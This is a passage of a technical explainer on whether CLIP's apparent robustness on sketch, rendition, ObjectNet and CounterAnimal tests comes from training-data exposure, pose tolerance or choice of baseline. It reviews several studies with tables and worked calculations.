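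Most of CLIP's advantage remained, however. The researchers estimate that the baseline curve predicts roughly 14% accuracy on sketches for a standard model with 68.3% accuracy on ImageNet. The version of CLIP trained without look-alikes of ImageNet-Sketch scored 44.8%, so its effective robustness was still about 31 points, compared with about 36 before the removal.

The researchers also repeated the experiment without adding ImageNet's photographs. The model trained without look-alikes of images from any of the six tests scored 42.0% on sketches, 67.3% on renditions and 42.2% on ObjectNet. A standard ResNet-101 scored 27.6%, 39.8% and 36.6%, even though its ImageNet accuracy was almost 16 points higher.

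The similarity measure comes from a CLIP model and may miss some look-alikes. The researchers compared it with a larger CLIP model and found that the two mostly agreed, but both models could miss the same look-alikes.

A more serious limitation is that the threshold equalises only the closest match to each test picture, so the number of fairly close matches can still differ. After the removal, LAION still had 8.9 million pictures with a similarity just below the threshold for ImageNet-Sketch (at least 90% of it), while ImageNet had 131,000. CLIP therefore trained on nearly 70 times as many pictures moderately similar to the test sketches as the ImageNet models did.

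Another experiment in the same study suggests that such pictures matter. The researchers discarded the half of the same 200 million LAION pictures that was least similar to the six tests, and average accuracy on those tests stayed at 50.7%. Training on a different set of 100 million pictures, chosen by removing near-duplicates without reference to the tests, gave only 43.7%. CLIP evidently gained little on these tests from the pictures least like them.

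### Separating photographs from renditions

Removing images that resemble a dog sketch doesn't remove sketches of cats, chairs or bicycles, as Mayilvahanan and colleagues acknowledged in 2023. They thought removing a whole style would need a nearly perfect classifier and a clear definition of the style, and they were unsure whether a tattoo or a small sketch on a real object should count as a sketch.

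A year later, in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, Mayilvahanan and colleagues attempted this separation. One of them labelled 19,000 LAION pictures by hand as natural, rendition or ambiguous. Pictures with fine surface texture counted as natural, and those with flat or simplified texture as renditions. A tattoo on a clearly visible arm, for example, was ambiguous. Two colleagues relabelled 3,000 pictures, and the majority vote matched the original label for 93% of them.

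They trained classifiers on these labels and set them so strictly that 98% of the pictures selected in a check were correct. Applied to the 200 million deduplicated LAION pictures, the classifiers produced two new training sets:

- LAION-Natural, with about 57 million pictures
- LAION-Rendition, with about 16 million pictures.

The researchers left out the remaining pictures because the classifiers' confidence was too low. By this strict standard, 7.9% of LAION's pictures are renditions, compared with 0.4% of ImageNet's. LAION is also much larger, so it has roughly 3,000 times as many clear renditions as ImageNet.

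They then trained a separate ViT-B/32 on each of four sets of the same size. One was LAION-Natural, two were LAION-Natural with some pictures replaced by renditions, and the last was a random sample of LAION. The table gives average accuracy in percent. The photograph tests are ImageNet's validation set, ImageNetV2, ImageNet-A, ObjectNet and the photographs in DomainNet. The rendition tests are ImageNet-Sketch, ImageNet-Rendition and the five other styles in DomainNet. For the cleaned tests, the researchers used their classifiers to keep only pictures that were clearly photographs in the photograph tests and clearly renditions in the rendition tests.

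| Training set (57 million pictures) | Photograph tests | Rendition tests | Photograph tests, cleaned | Rendition tests, cleaned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAION-Natural | 36.9 | 22.0 | 39.7 | 17.8 |
| The same, with 13 million renditions swapped in | 37.3 | 40.5 | 39.0 | 40.8 |
| The same, with 16 million renditions swapped in | 36.9 | 41.5 | 38.6 | 42.1 |
| Random sample of LAION | 37.6 | 40.7 | 37.0 | 39.6 |

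Replacing 13 million training images with renditions raised accuracy on the cleaned rendition tests from 17.8% to 40.8%. The gain can't come from more training data, because the training set stayed the same size, or from a generally better model, because accuracy on photographs hardly changed. The classifiers' strictness can't explain it either, because the training sets with the added renditions also lack the ambiguous pictures.

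The random sample did about as well on renditions, although only an estimated 4.5 to 8 million of its pictures were renditions. Beyond the first few million, extra renditions seem to add little. (The random sample also contains ambiguous pictures, some of which are partly drawn, so the comparison isn't exact.)

The effect was stable across training sets from 4 million to 57 million pictures. On most of the cleaned rendition tests, a model trained only on natural pictures had about 40% of the accuracy of one trained on an equally large sample of LAION. On the photograph tests, the model trained on natural pictures did as well or better. The researchers expect the same result with larger datasets, but they had too few clearly natural pictures to test this at CLIP's scale.

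Effective robustness followed the same pattern. On ImageNet-Sketch and ImageNet-Rendition, models trained on LAION-Natural were much closer to the baseline curve than those trained on LAION-Rendition. The researchers conclude that training on web data gives an illusion of generalisation, and that CLIP trained on one kind of image is about as limited as the older ImageNet models.

But their own results show that some knowledge transfers. When they added renditions to natural-image training sets of different sizes, the models trained on more natural images needed far fewer renditions to reach the same accuracy on the rendition tests. Models apparently learn a good deal from natural images that they can use on renditions once they have trained on some renditions.

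The researchers didn't control which objects appear in each training set. If LAION-Rendition has more pictures of the tested animals, for example, part of the gain on renditions could come from the animals instead of the style. But a large effect like this should also have raised accuracy on photographs of the same classes. That accuracy stayed nearly constant, so the difference in objects is unlikely to explain most of the result.

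### Why the two results are compatible

Removing look-alikes lowered CLIP's accuracy on sketches by about 6 points, while removing renditions lowered its accuracy on the cleaned rendition tests by more than half. These results are compatible because the look-alike experiment left most of LAION's renditions in place. In their 2024 study, Mayilvahanan and colleagues ran their classifiers on the training set from which they had earlier removed the look-alikes of all six tests. At least 6.4% of the remaining pictures, or more than 11 million, were renditions. About three quarters of the clear renditions in LAION were still there.

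CLIP trained on the random sample of LAION performed well on renditions with fewer than that, so it should be expected to perform well after look-alikes are removed. CLIP seems to need a reasonable number of training pictures in a similar style, but it doesn't need a close match for each test picture.

A model can classify a sketch of a dog even when its training set has no similar sketch. Kempf and colleagues suggest that it does this through compositional generalisation, which means handling a new combination of things that were familiar separately. In their account, the model learns about dogs from photographs and about sketches from drawings of other things, then combines the two.

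Their controlled experiments with mixtures of styles support this. The table shows how much each kind of exposure added to the 19.5% accuracy of a model trained only on photographs.

| Added to the photographs | Accuracy on the test sketches (%) | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Sketches of unrelated classes | 27.1 | 7.6 |
| Clip art, paintings and other styles, but no sketches | 30.1 | 10.6 |
| Both | 36.9 | 17.4 |
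| Other styles and sketches that include the tested classes | 44.3 | 24.8 |

Sketches of unrelated things and pictures in other styles each helped, and their combined effect was close to the sum of the two. Together they gave about 70% of the gain from training on sketches of the tested classes. If the same is true of LAION, removing the closest look-alikes should have only a modest effect. Kempf and colleagues caution that other factors could have contributed to the earlier result, and their training sets were much smaller than LAION.

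The model in the second row trained on no sketches, but it did train on clip art and paintings, which Mayilvahanan and colleagues would also class as renditions. Its result contradicts the claim that CLIP must train on a style to do well on it only if sketches count as a separate style from other drawn and painted pictures.

Exposure to a style is also not always enough for a model to recognize new classes in that style. In the earlier DomainNet example, the model had trained on doodles of some classes but failed on doodles of the others. Kempf and colleagues suspected that the captions might have led the model to treat doodles as a separate category, because half of them named the style. They trained a new model with captions that never mentioned the style. Its final vectors for doodles were more similar to those for other pictures, but its accuracy on the classes it had not seen as doodles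 was even lower, at 0.7% instead of 1.7%.

### ObjectNet as an exception

The evidence for exposure is limited to drawings and other renditions. LAION-400M contains no near-copies of ObjectNet's pictures, and removing look-alikes had no clear effect. Mayilvahanan and colleagues also found no significant difference in how closely the best matches from ImageNet and LAION resembled ObjectNet's pictures. For sketches and renditions, LAION's best matches were clearly closer than ImageNet's.

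Removing renditions from the training set hardly changed CLIP's effective robustness on ObjectNet, so exposure to artwork can't explain CLIP's lead there. This is unsurprising, since ObjectNet consists of photographs.

A defender of the exposure view could argue that the web has many casual snapshots of household objects, including objects lying on their sides or in the wrong room, and that these could have prepared CLIP for ObjectNet. Nguyen and colleagues found that Reddit's pictures were the best of six sources for ObjectNet, which is consistent with this argument. Testing it directly would require separating casual photographs from conventional ones, as Mayilvahanan and colleagues separated natural pictures from renditions.

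### Whether exposure counts as robustness

Someone who needs to classify drawings may not care why CLIP is good at it. If people mostly want to classify the kinds of pictures found on the web, training on web images is a legitimate way to make a model reliable. ResNet-101 lacks this advantage because ImageNet's creators chose to exclude drawings. People have also seen many drawings before they are tested, and their ability to recognise a sketch is not usually dismissed for that reason.

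This is a good defence of CLIP as a practical tool, but it doesn't justify using scores on sketches to predict how CLIP will do on a kind of picture that is rare in its training data. A test on such pictures is more relevant to that prediction.

When OpenAI introduced CLIP, it reported that the model did poorly on MNIST, a set of small black-and-white images of handwritten digits and one of the easiest standard tests in machine learning. Zero-shot CLIP classified only 88% of the digits correctly, fewer than a simple linear classifier that used the raw pixel values. OpenAI searched CLIP's training set for similar images and found almost none. CLIP did well on digitally rendered text, which is common in its training data.

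OpenAI concluded that CLIP does little to solve the underlying problem of networks failing on unfamiliar data. CLIP instead relies on a training set so large and varied that hardly anything is unfamiliar, and OpenAI called it naive to hope that such a set would cover all data.

The comparison on MNIST is somewhat unfair to CLIP because, unlike zero-shot CLIP, the linear classifier learned from labelled digits. CLIP's 88% accuracy is also far above the 10% expected from guessing, so it must have used something it learned from other images, perhaps from printed numbers. But telling ten digits apart is much easier than choosing among ImageNet's 1,000 classes, and CLIP still got about one digit in eight wrong.

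## Whether the ObjectNet gain shows tolerance of unusual viewpoints

CLIP scores 72.3% on ObjectNet and ResNet-101 scores 32.6%. Exposure to drawings can't explain this gap, because ObjectNet contains only photographs. CLIP could be better at recognising objects from unusual angles, since workers turned each object to a random position before photographing it. However, ObjectNet also differs from ImageNet in the rooms, the clutter around the object, the camera and lighting, the particular objects people own and the wording of the class names, and any of these differences could contribute to CLIP's higher score.

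The choice of classes probably matters least, since Barbu and colleagues found the 113 shared classes only slightly harder than average on ImageNet.

### Accuracy by room, camera position and rotation

Barbu and colleagues broke down ResNet-152's accuracy by the three properties they had randomised. The best and worst settings differed by 20 points for the object's rotation, 15 for the camera position and 15 for the room. They report that accuracy on the better settings alone comes close to ImageNet accuracy, and conclude that the three properties explain much of the drop.

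Their method exaggerates the differences, however. They ranked the settings from best to worst separately for each class, then averaged the ranked results across classes. The best room might be the kitchen for teapots and the bedroom for hammers, and with few pictures per class, one room will come out best by luck. Each shared class has about 164 pictures, or 41 per room. Suppose the room made no difference and the true accuracy was 29% everywhere. The measured accuracy for one room would still have a standard error of

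$$\sqrt{\frac{0.29 \times 0.71}{41}} \approx 0.071,$$

or 7.1 points. Among four such measurements, the highest exceeds the lowest by about 2.06 standard errors on average. That is about 15 points, as large as the reported difference between rooms. For three camera positions, the same calculation gives about 10 points. Both figures would be somewhat lower in practice because many classes are much easier or harder than average. The breakdown is therefore weak evidence that the room matters, and only slightly better evidence for the camera position.

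Rotation has many more settings and fewer pictures for each, so chance affects its results more. Its labels are also the least reliable of the three. They record the position given in the phone instructions, which may differ from the actual one because some objects are hard to hold or balance as instructed.

The retraining experiment is also hard to interpret. Eight ObjectNet pictures per class added only 10 points, whereas eight per class had typically added about 37 points on 11 other datasets. But the comparison appears uneven, because the classifiers for those datasets started from a single picture per class and had more to learn, while ResNet-152 had already trained on ImageNet's photographs of the shared classes. With all 313 ObjectNet classes, accuracy was only 23% after eight pictures per class, 28% after 16 and 31% after 64.

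Still, a new last layer should be able to correct for a simple, uniform difference, such as the colours that phone cameras produce, so differences of that kind probably aren't the main problem. But the experiment can't separate the effect of pose from that of clutter.

### Clutter and class names

Borji (2020), in *ObjectNet Dataset*, measured the effect of clutter more directly. He drew a box around the named object in all 18,574 pictures of the shared classes, then tested six ImageNet-trained networks on the contents of the boxes. Accuracy was 20 to 30 points higher than on the whole pictures. For bananas, it rose from 26.9% to 70.3%.

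Borji's networks scored lower on whole pictures than Barbu and colleagues' networks did, perhaps because he processed the images differently. Cropping raised scores by only about 10 to 15 points over the original figures from Barbu and colleagues. Borji repeats this estimate in a longer version, *Contemplating real-world object classification* (2021). He calculates that even a 30-point gain over the original figures would leave scores on ObjectNet at least 15 points below those on ImageNet. Clutter and framing therefore explain part of the drop, but probably not all of it.

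Cropping also makes the target object larger, so the experiment doesn't show whether the networks had trouble with its small size or with the objects around it. Borji suspected that ObjectNet's pictures were more cluttered than ImageNet's, but he didn't measure this. Barbu and colleagues describe many of the backgrounds as fairly uncluttered.

Borji did not test any CLIP models. If CLIP is better at picking out a small object in a busy room, its lead over ResNet-101 should shrink when both models are given only the boxed objects. This experiment would take little work, since Borji has published his code and data.

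While drawing the boxes, he also found pictures with wrong labels, dim light or a hand covering most of the object. Some objects were unusual examples of their class, and some were recognisable only from the printing on them. None of these difficulties involves an unusual viewpoint, and training on web pictures might have prepared CLIP for several of them.

Class names account for only a small part of CLIP's lead. Radford and colleagues raised CLIP's accuracy by 2.3 points by using ObjectNet's own class names. Without that gain, its lead over ResNet-101 would be 37.4 points instead of 39.7. A standard ImageNet model can't benefit from better names because its last layer has no text input.

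### Tests that change only the pose

*Progress and limitations of deep networks to recognize objects in unusual poses* (Abbas and Deny, 2022) aims to isolate the effect of pose, using 3D computer models of 17 objects, including a jeep, a park bench and a hammerhead shark. Abbas and Deny turned each object in two-degree steps around each of three axes separately and placed it on three backgrounds, making 27,540 images. They kept only objects that a ResNet-50 recognised more than 90% of the time when nearly upright, so a failure on a turned object was probably due to the turn.

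All 38 networks did worse on the turned objects, by 29.5 points on average. Accuracy was lowest at 90 degrees. Noisy Student EfficientNet-L2, trained with 300 million extra images, lost the least, at 14.5 points. Networks trained on very large datasets generally did best, except for the three CLIP models.

These results don't show whether the CLIP model that scored 72.3% on ObjectNet tolerates unusual viewpoints, because Abbas and Deny tested only smaller CLIP models. The best-known of these, ViT-B/16, scores about 54% on ObjectNet, well below Noisy Student's 68.5%. Size also seems to affect how well a network handles unusual poses. A smaller Noisy Student network, trained on the same 300 million images, did no better than many networks trained on far fewer. The CLIP models were also not fine-tuned on ImageNet's classes, unlike the other networks with very large training sets.

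Abbas and Deny also used real objects from CO3D, a collection of videos that people filmed while walking around an object. Two of the CLIP models did nearly as well on these pictures as on ImageNetV2. However, walking around an object shows it from different sides without turning it over. CLIP may do well on an upright object seen from behind and badly on the same object lying on its side, and ObjectNet mixes both kinds of change.

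Twelve prompts with words such as "flipped" and "upside-down" gave CLIP slightly higher accuracy on rotated objects than its 80 standard prompts, but lower accuracy on upright ones. The small gain suggests that most of the difficulty lies in the image features rather than the wording of the prompts.

*The Robustness Limits of SoTA Vision Models to Natural Variation* (2022) compares pose with other factors, using zero-shot CLIP models and the prompt "a photo of a" followed by the class name. The table gives accuracy in percent.

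| What varies | CLIP, 400 million pairs | CLIP, LAION-2B |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (standard view) | 30.1 | 31.9 |
| Colour of the lighting | 28.3 | 31.9 |
| Background | 23.6 | 26.8 |
| Size of the object | 18.4 | 18.2 |
| Pose | 16.0 | 15.9 |

Changing the pose has the largest effect, cutting accuracy roughly in half. LAION-2B has five times as many image-text pairs as OpenAI's training set, but the model trained on it does no better than OpenAI's when pose varies, though it loses less accuracy when the lighting or background changes. The test images are difficult for CLIP even in the standard view, so the size of these drops may not carry over to ObjectNet, but the results don't suggest that CLIP handles pose especially well.

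CLIP still loses accuracy on unusual viewpoints when a classifier is fitted to its features. In *Not all Views are Created Equal* (2024), a linear probe on CLIP scored 89.6% on stable viewpoints in one collection of objects, 74.0% on unusual ones and 63.2% on "accidental" ones, where the angle hides much of the object's shape. On a second collection, the figures were 98.8%, 95.2% and 77.5%.

Similar errors occur with household objects in real rooms. *The Bare Necessities* (2024) gives the example of a computer monitor that CLIP labelled "power strip" from one viewpoint and "paper cutter" from another.

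Some studies report larger effects by comparing an average view with the best one. *Active Open-Vocabulary Recognition* (2023) tested CLIP on objects from 144 viewpoints. Average accuracy was 23.8%, and the best viewpoint for each class was 40.1 points higher on average. Choosing the best of 144 results afterwards exaggerates the difference, for the same reason that ranking ObjectNet's rooms did, but viewpoint probably still has a substantial effect.

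### How several small improvements could add up

Abbas and Deny also shrank objects while turning them. For most networks, accuracy on small, turned objects was fairly close to accuracy on small objects multiplied by accuracy on turned objects.

If the same rule holds for ObjectNet, CLIP could have a large lead without being especially good at handling any one difficulty. Suppose a standard model is right 70% of the time when faced with unusual poses, and likewise with clutter and with unfamiliar examples of an object. Faced with all three together, it would be right $0.7^3$, or 34%, of the time. A model with 90% on each would score $0.9^3$, or 73%. The 70% and 90% are invented, but the resulting scores are close to the real ones for ResNet-101 and CLIP. A model that handled pose perfectly but stayed at 70% on the other two would reach only 49%. On these assumptions, tolerance of pose alone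 couldn't produce a gain of 40 points.

### Comparison with people

Some of ObjectNet's viewpoints are hard for people too. *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses* (Ollikka, Abbas and colleagues, 2024) tested 24 people, five image classifiers and several models that also process text on pictures of upright and turned objects. Each chose between two names for the object, so guessing would give 50%. Half of the people saw each picture for 40 milliseconds and half for 150, followed by a flickering pattern that interrupted further processing. The people then all saw the pictures again with no time limit.

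| Viewer | Upright (%) | Turned (%) |
|---|---|---|
| People, no time limit | 98.0 | 98.9 |
| People, 150 milliseconds | 98.0 | 88.4 |
| People, 40 milliseconds | 90.2 | 69.8 |
| Five image classifiers, average | 99.6 | 67.1 |
| SigLIP | 98.0 | 84.0 |
| GPT-4o | 100 | 84.8 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 100 | 97.7 |

With no time limit, people took about two seconds and made almost no mistakes. With only 40 milliseconds, they recognised rotated objects about as well as the image classifiers did, though even then their errors differed from the classifiers'. Ollikka and colleagues infer that people need extra processing to recognise an object in an odd pose.

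SigLIP is the most relevant model here because it is a successor to CLIP that also learns by matching pictures with text. On turned objects, it scored 84.0%, 16.9 points above the classifiers' 67.1%. Half of all guesses are correct, so if a model either recognises an object or guesses, SigLIP recognised 68% of the objects and the classifiers recognised 34%. This is the best evidence here that a CLIP-style model can handle unusual poses better than classifiers fine-tuned on ImageNet.

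However, the selection of pictures may have favoured SigLIP. Ollikka and colleagues included 45 turned objects because an EfficientNet had misclassified them, and offered its wrong answer as the alternative. The five classifiers tended to make the same mistakes, scoring 54.2% on these pictures and 80.0% on the turned objects that EfficientNet had classified correctly. SigLIP was trained differently and might share fewer of those mistakes. It is also a later model than the original CLIP, so its score can't explain CLIP's 2021 ObjectNet result.

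### Pose in ImageNet's own photographs

Tu, Deng and Gedeon (2023), in *A Closer Look at the Robustness of Contrastive Language-Image Pre-Training (CLIP)*, compared 51 zero-shot CLIP models with 127 ImageNet models on ordinary photographs. They used ImageNet-X, which labels ImageNet's validation pictures for properties such as an unusual pose or a partly visible object. They measured the models' effective robustness on each property separately, using accuracy on the whole set as the standard accuracy.

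| Result for CLIP | Properties |
|---|---|
| More robust than ImageNet models | subcategory, smaller object, larger object, colour, shape, texture |
| About the same | background |
| Less robust | pose, partial view |

The tenth property they studied was pattern, which they don't place in any of these groups. They didn't include lighting among the ten.

CLIP is therefore worse than ImageNet models of similar overall accuracy on the property that ObjectNet seems to test. CLIP models trained on OpenAI's data did better on pose and background than those trained on LAION, so the training images matter here too. *Toward a Holistic Evaluation of Robustness in CLIP Models* (Tu, Deng and Gedeon, 2024) repeated the analysis with 84 zero-shot CLIP models and again found a weakness on pose. Changing the prompts didn't alter CLIP's robustness to individual properties.

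But ImageNet-X can't establish whether CLIP's gain on ObjectNet comes from tolerance of unusual viewpoints. Its pictures show poses that people chose to photograph and share, and ImageNet models are trained on a similar mix of poses. A chair on its side in a bathroom may be equally rare in the training data of both kinds of model. The ImageNet-X result still shows that CLIP's advantage on other properties doesn't automatically extend to pose.

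### Recognising a turned object and judging how far it has turned

Many recent studies of rotation test a different ability. *V-CAPE* (2026) tested CLIP and two related models on whether a picture showed the left, right or front of an object. The models were correct 33 to 47% of the time, little better than the 33% expected from guessing among three equally common answers, and tended to answer "front". *Rotated, but How Far?* (Wang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) showed two views of the same object to 12 models that combine images and text. The models could usually detect whether the object had turned (87.8% on average) but performed close to chance at classifying the turn as small, medium or large.

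A model could do poorly on these tests of judging rotation and still recognise rotated objects well. An encoder that gave a chair the same features from every angle would name it equally well in any pose but couldn't tell the poses apart.

A model can recognize a rotated image without being able to predict how an image will look after rotation. In *Readable Yet Unpredictable* (2026), many models could read both an original image of text and a rotated copy, but their accuracy was close to zero when they saw only the original and had to predict how it would look rotated.

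*Evaluating Foundation Models' 3D Understanding Through Multi-View Correspondence Analysis* (2025) is somewhat closer to object recognition, since it tests whether an encoder's features identify the same parts of a scene from new viewpoints. CLIP was among the most stable encoders at extreme viewpoints, while SigLIP2, a later related model, got much worse. This favours CLIP, but the task was to mark regions of an image rather than name objects.

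### What an ObjectNet score supports

A high ObjectNet score shows that a model can name common household objects in casual photographs where pose, room and camera position vary together, which is useful to someone building an app that identifies things around the house. The score doesn't show how much accuracy the model loses when only the viewpoint changes, and the more controlled tests suggest that CLIP loses a good deal.

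Barbu and colleagues recorded the requested rotation of every object, so researchers could use the existing pictures to compare CLIP's lead over standard models on usual poses with its lead on unusual ones. The comparison should use odds rather than percentages, for the same reason given earlier for using logits. The following accuracies are invented.

| Model | Usual poses | Unusual poses | Odds of a correct answer fall by a factor of |
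|---|---|---|---|
| Standard ImageNet model | 50% | 25% | 3 |
| CLIP, if it has no special tolerance of pose | 90% | 75% | 3 |
| CLIP, if it tolerates unusual poses better | 80% | 75% | 1.3 |

Both versions of CLIP lead the standard model by 50 points on unusual poses. In the second row, CLIP is better at recognising objects in any pose, and an unusual pose lowers its accuracy as much as it lowers the standard model's. Only the last row would show greater tolerance of pose.

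Researchers should decide which poses count as usual before looking at the results, so that the best settings aren't chosen by luck again. They should also check a sample of the pictures by eye, because workers didn't always rotate the objects as requested. Repeating the comparison on Borji's boxes would reduce the effect of clutter, and using many standard models would show how much the result depends on the choice of ResNet-101. ObjectNet is large enough for this. Even if only a tenth of the 18,574 shared-class pictures showed usual poses, the margin of error on a model's accuracy for that group would be about 2.3 points.

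## Whether the advantage holds under other yardsticks and other tests

CLIP's effective robustness of 35 points on sketches depends on predicting its score from ImageNet accuracy alone and on using tests designed with ImageNet-trained networks in mind. Changing either choice can shrink or reverse the advantage.

### The problem with a single reference test

A model usually does best on pictures like its training pictures. ImageNet's validation photographs are very similar to ResNet-101's training set and less similar to CLIP's, so CLIP's ImageNet accuracy may understate how good a classifier it is in general. If so, the baseline curve predicts too low a score for CLIP on sketches, and any accuracy above that prediction counts as robustness.

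Shi, Carlini and colleagues (2023), in *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data*, showed that the choice of reference test can reverse the result. They compared 36 models trained on ImageNet with 13 CLIP models trained on YFCC-15M, using ImageNetV2 as the shifted test. They made a second reference test from YFCC by matching captions to ImageNet's class names and holding out a balanced sample of images. The YFCC models were mostly above the line for ImageNet models when ImageNet was the reference, but switching the reference to YFCC put the ImageNet models mostly above the line for YFCC models.

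Adding a second reference test also shrinks the advantage of models trained without captions. On CIFAR-10.2, a newer version of the CIFAR-10 test, classifiers trained on ImageNet had an average effective robustness of 3.9 points when CIFAR-10 was the only reference. Adding ImageNet as a second reference reduced it to 0.6 points.

### Predicting accuracy from two reference tests

Shi and colleagues therefore predict shifted accuracy from two reference tests at once, one for each training set. If a model has accuracy $x$ on the first and $y$ on the second, its expected accuracy on the shifted test is

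$$\beta(x,y) = \mathrm{expit}\big(w_x\,\mathrm{logit}(x) + w_y\,\mathrm{logit}(y) + b\big),$$

where expit converts a logit back into an accuracy. Effective robustness is still the actual score minus the expected one:

$$\rho(f) = \mathrm{acc}_{\text{shifted}}(f) - \beta\big(\mathrm{acc}_1(f), \mathrm{acc}_2(f)\big).$$

The baseline is now a plane instead of a line, fitted to models trained on each dataset alone and models trained on mixtures of the two.

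In the following example all the numbers are invented, including the fitted values $w_x = 0.5$, $w_y = 1.5$ and $b = -1.65$.

| Test | Standard ImageNet model | CLIP-style model |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 75% | 75% |
| Captioned web pictures | 50% | 75% |
| Sketches | 25% | 65% |

1. With ImageNet as the only reference, both models should score 25% on sketches, so the CLIP-style model has an effective robustness of 40 points.
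2. To use both references, take the logits. They are 1.10 for 75% and 0 for 50%.
3. For the standard model, the plane gives $0.5 \times 1.10 + 1.5 \times 0 - 1.65 = -1.10$, or 25%. Its effective robustness is zero.
4. For the CLIP-style model, it gives $0.5 \times 1.10 + 1.5 \times 1.10 - 1.65 = 0.55$, or about 63%. Its effective robustness is about 2 points.

The CLIP-style model is still 40 points more accurate on sketches. Under the two-reference measure, its higher accuracy on web pictures accounts for about 38 of those points.

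### How much of the advantage remains

Shi and colleagues made this comparison with CLIP models trained on 15 million pairs from either LAION or YFCC. The table shows how many more points of effective robustness these models had than the average ImageNet model.

| Shifted test | LAION, ImageNet as reference | LAION, two references | YFCC, ImageNet as reference | YFCC, two references |
|---|---|---|---|---|
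| ImageNetV2 | 2.6 | −0.1 | 2.9 | 0.0 |
| ImageNet-Rendition | 18.9 | −0.1 | 6.2 | 1.5 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 16.3 | −0.4 | 3.2 | 0.8 |
| ObjectNet | 6.1 | 0.6 | 4.3 | 0.5 |

The advantage almost disappears. The plane also fits much better than the line on ImageNet-Rendition and ImageNet-Sketch, where the advantage was largest. In the comparison with LAION, $r^2$ rose from 0.216 to 0.982 on renditions and from 0.281 to 0.937 on sketches, but only from 0.849 to 0.906 on ObjectNet.

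However, the plane was fitted partly to these CLIP models. Models trained on LAION do relatively well on the LAION reference test, so one can nearly identify a model's training set from its two reference scores. A plane fitted to both groups can therefore hide much of any consistent difference between them. Models left out of the fit are a better check for such a difference.

Shi and colleagues tested models from OpenCLIP, an open reimplementation of CLIP. Those trained on LAION had an effective robustness of 39.8 points on renditions with ImageNet as the only reference, and 7.5 points with two references. Adding the second reference lowered it from 38.9 to −1.3 on sketches and from 6.9 to −1.4 on ObjectNet. About a fifth of the advantage therefore remained on renditions, and none on the other two tests. WiSE-FT models pretrained on LAION kept more, with 10.2 points on sketches, but Shi and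 colleagues draw no firm conclusion from this because the training distribution is unclear after weight averaging.

One study concludes that zero-shot CLIP models do not have greater effective robustness than standard classifiers. It could not check this for OpenAI's own CLIP because its method requires knowing the training data.

The result also depends on what the second reference test contains. Shi and colleagues assume that pictures from ImageNet, YFCC and LAION are close to one another compared with sketches. That is doubtful for LAION, which has a much larger share of renditions than ImageNet. If the LAION reference test includes drawings, it partly measures how well a model recognises drawings, so we would expect it to predict accuracy on sketches. The finding would then be further evidence that CLIP's training images explain its advantage, rather than evidence that there was no advantage.

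Someone choosing a model only for its accuracy on shifted pictures can ignore the baseline if their own pictures resemble the test. CLIP is 35 points more accurate than ResNet-101 on sketches, and Shi and colleagues accept that CLIP models can have high accuracy on shifted data. But a lead on these tests is still a poor guide to accuracy on kinds of picture that are rare in CLIP's training data.

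### CounterAnimal

OpenAI's researchers cautioned in 2021 that CLIP might rely on misleading patterns that appear in both its training images and the tests. Such patterns are hard to notice because they raise the score. If polar bears nearly always stand on snow in both web images and the test, a model that mainly recognises snow will do well.

Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features*, built a test called CounterAnimal to find these patterns:

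1. They took animal names from ImageNet's classes and downloaded the latest 300 to 800 photographs of each from iNaturalist, a site where people share sightings of wildlife.
2. They removed photographs that were mislabelled, damaged or unclear.
3. They labelled each background by hand, with categories such as snow, grass, water and sky.
4. They ran a CLIP ViT-B/32 trained on LAION-400M on the photographs, and kept the animals for which its accuracy differed by more than 5 points between backgrounds. The background with the highest accuracy became the "easy" group for that animal and the one with the lowest became the "hard" group.

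This left 45 animals, with 7,174 easy photographs and 5,926 hard ones. The CLIP model recognised 97.6% of polar bears on snow but 70.9% on grass, and 87.8% of vultures against the sky but 41.8% in trees.

The next table shows results for some of the models they tested, with all 1,000 ImageNet classes as possible answers. DataComp is a collection of captioned web pictures, filtered more strictly than LAION, and ConvNeXt is a modern convolutional network.

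| Model | Training images | Easy (%) | Hard (%) | Drop | Effective robustness, rough line |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/32 (used to build the set) | LAION-400M | 67.1 | 37.0 | 30.2 | −11.3 |
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | OpenAI's | 69.1 | 45.6 | 23.5 | −5.2 |
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | OpenAI's | 73.1 | 56.6 | 16.5 | 0.4 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14, 336 pixels | OpenAI's | 86.4 | 73.1 | 13.2 | −3.6 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | DataComp | 89.3 | 79.9 | 9.4 | −1.9 |
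| AlexNet | ImageNet | 59.6 | 39.2 | 20.3 | 0 |
| ResNet-101 | ImageNet | 81.8 | 68.2 | 13.6 | −1.0 |
| ViT-B/16 | ImageNet | 85.0 | 75.0 | 10.0 | 0.6 |
| ConvNeXt-L | ImageNet | 89.1 | 81.5 | 7.7 | 0 |

ImageNet models tend to have smaller drops in accuracy than CLIP models, and the project's web page, *Do CLIPs Always Generalize Better than ImageNet Models?*, describes the ImageNet models as more robust. But the size of the drop also depends on a model's general accuracy, and AlexNet's drop is larger than that of most CLIP models in the comparison.

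The last column adjusts for this as in the earlier example with sketches, using accuracy on the easy photographs as the standard accuracy. The line passes through AlexNet and ConvNeXt-L in logits, with a slope of 1.12 and an intercept of −0.87. All 13 other ImageNet models that Wang, Lin and colleagues tested are within three points of this line, while CLIP models are typically two to five points below it. Wang, Lin and colleagues also report that their conclusions hold for effective robustness. CLIP therefore does have a disadvantage on this test, but it is much smaller than its advantage on sketches.

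More training images didn't reliably help. A CLIP ViT-L/14 dropped by 17.6 points when trained on LAION-400M, 16.0 on the five times larger LAION-2B, and only 9.4 on DataComp's better-filtered images. Larger encoders also had smaller drops.

### Whether the test is unfair to CLIP

Selecting pictures that one kind of model gets wrong makes other kinds look better. CounterAnimal leaves out any animal whose background misleads ImageNet models but not CLIP, so it can't show which family relies more on backgrounds in general. ImageNet-A favors CLIP because it consists of pictures that a ResNet-50, a standard ImageNet model, got wrong.

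The scores show signs of this selection. Of the 21 CLIP models tested, the one used to build the set has the lowest effective robustness on the rough line. The next three lowest share its ViT-B/32 design but were trained on different data. Chance adds to the effect for the model used to build the set. Each animal has about 160 easy and 130 hard photographs, so the difference in accuracy between the two groups has a standard error of up to 6 points, and some animals will pass the 5-point threshold by luck.

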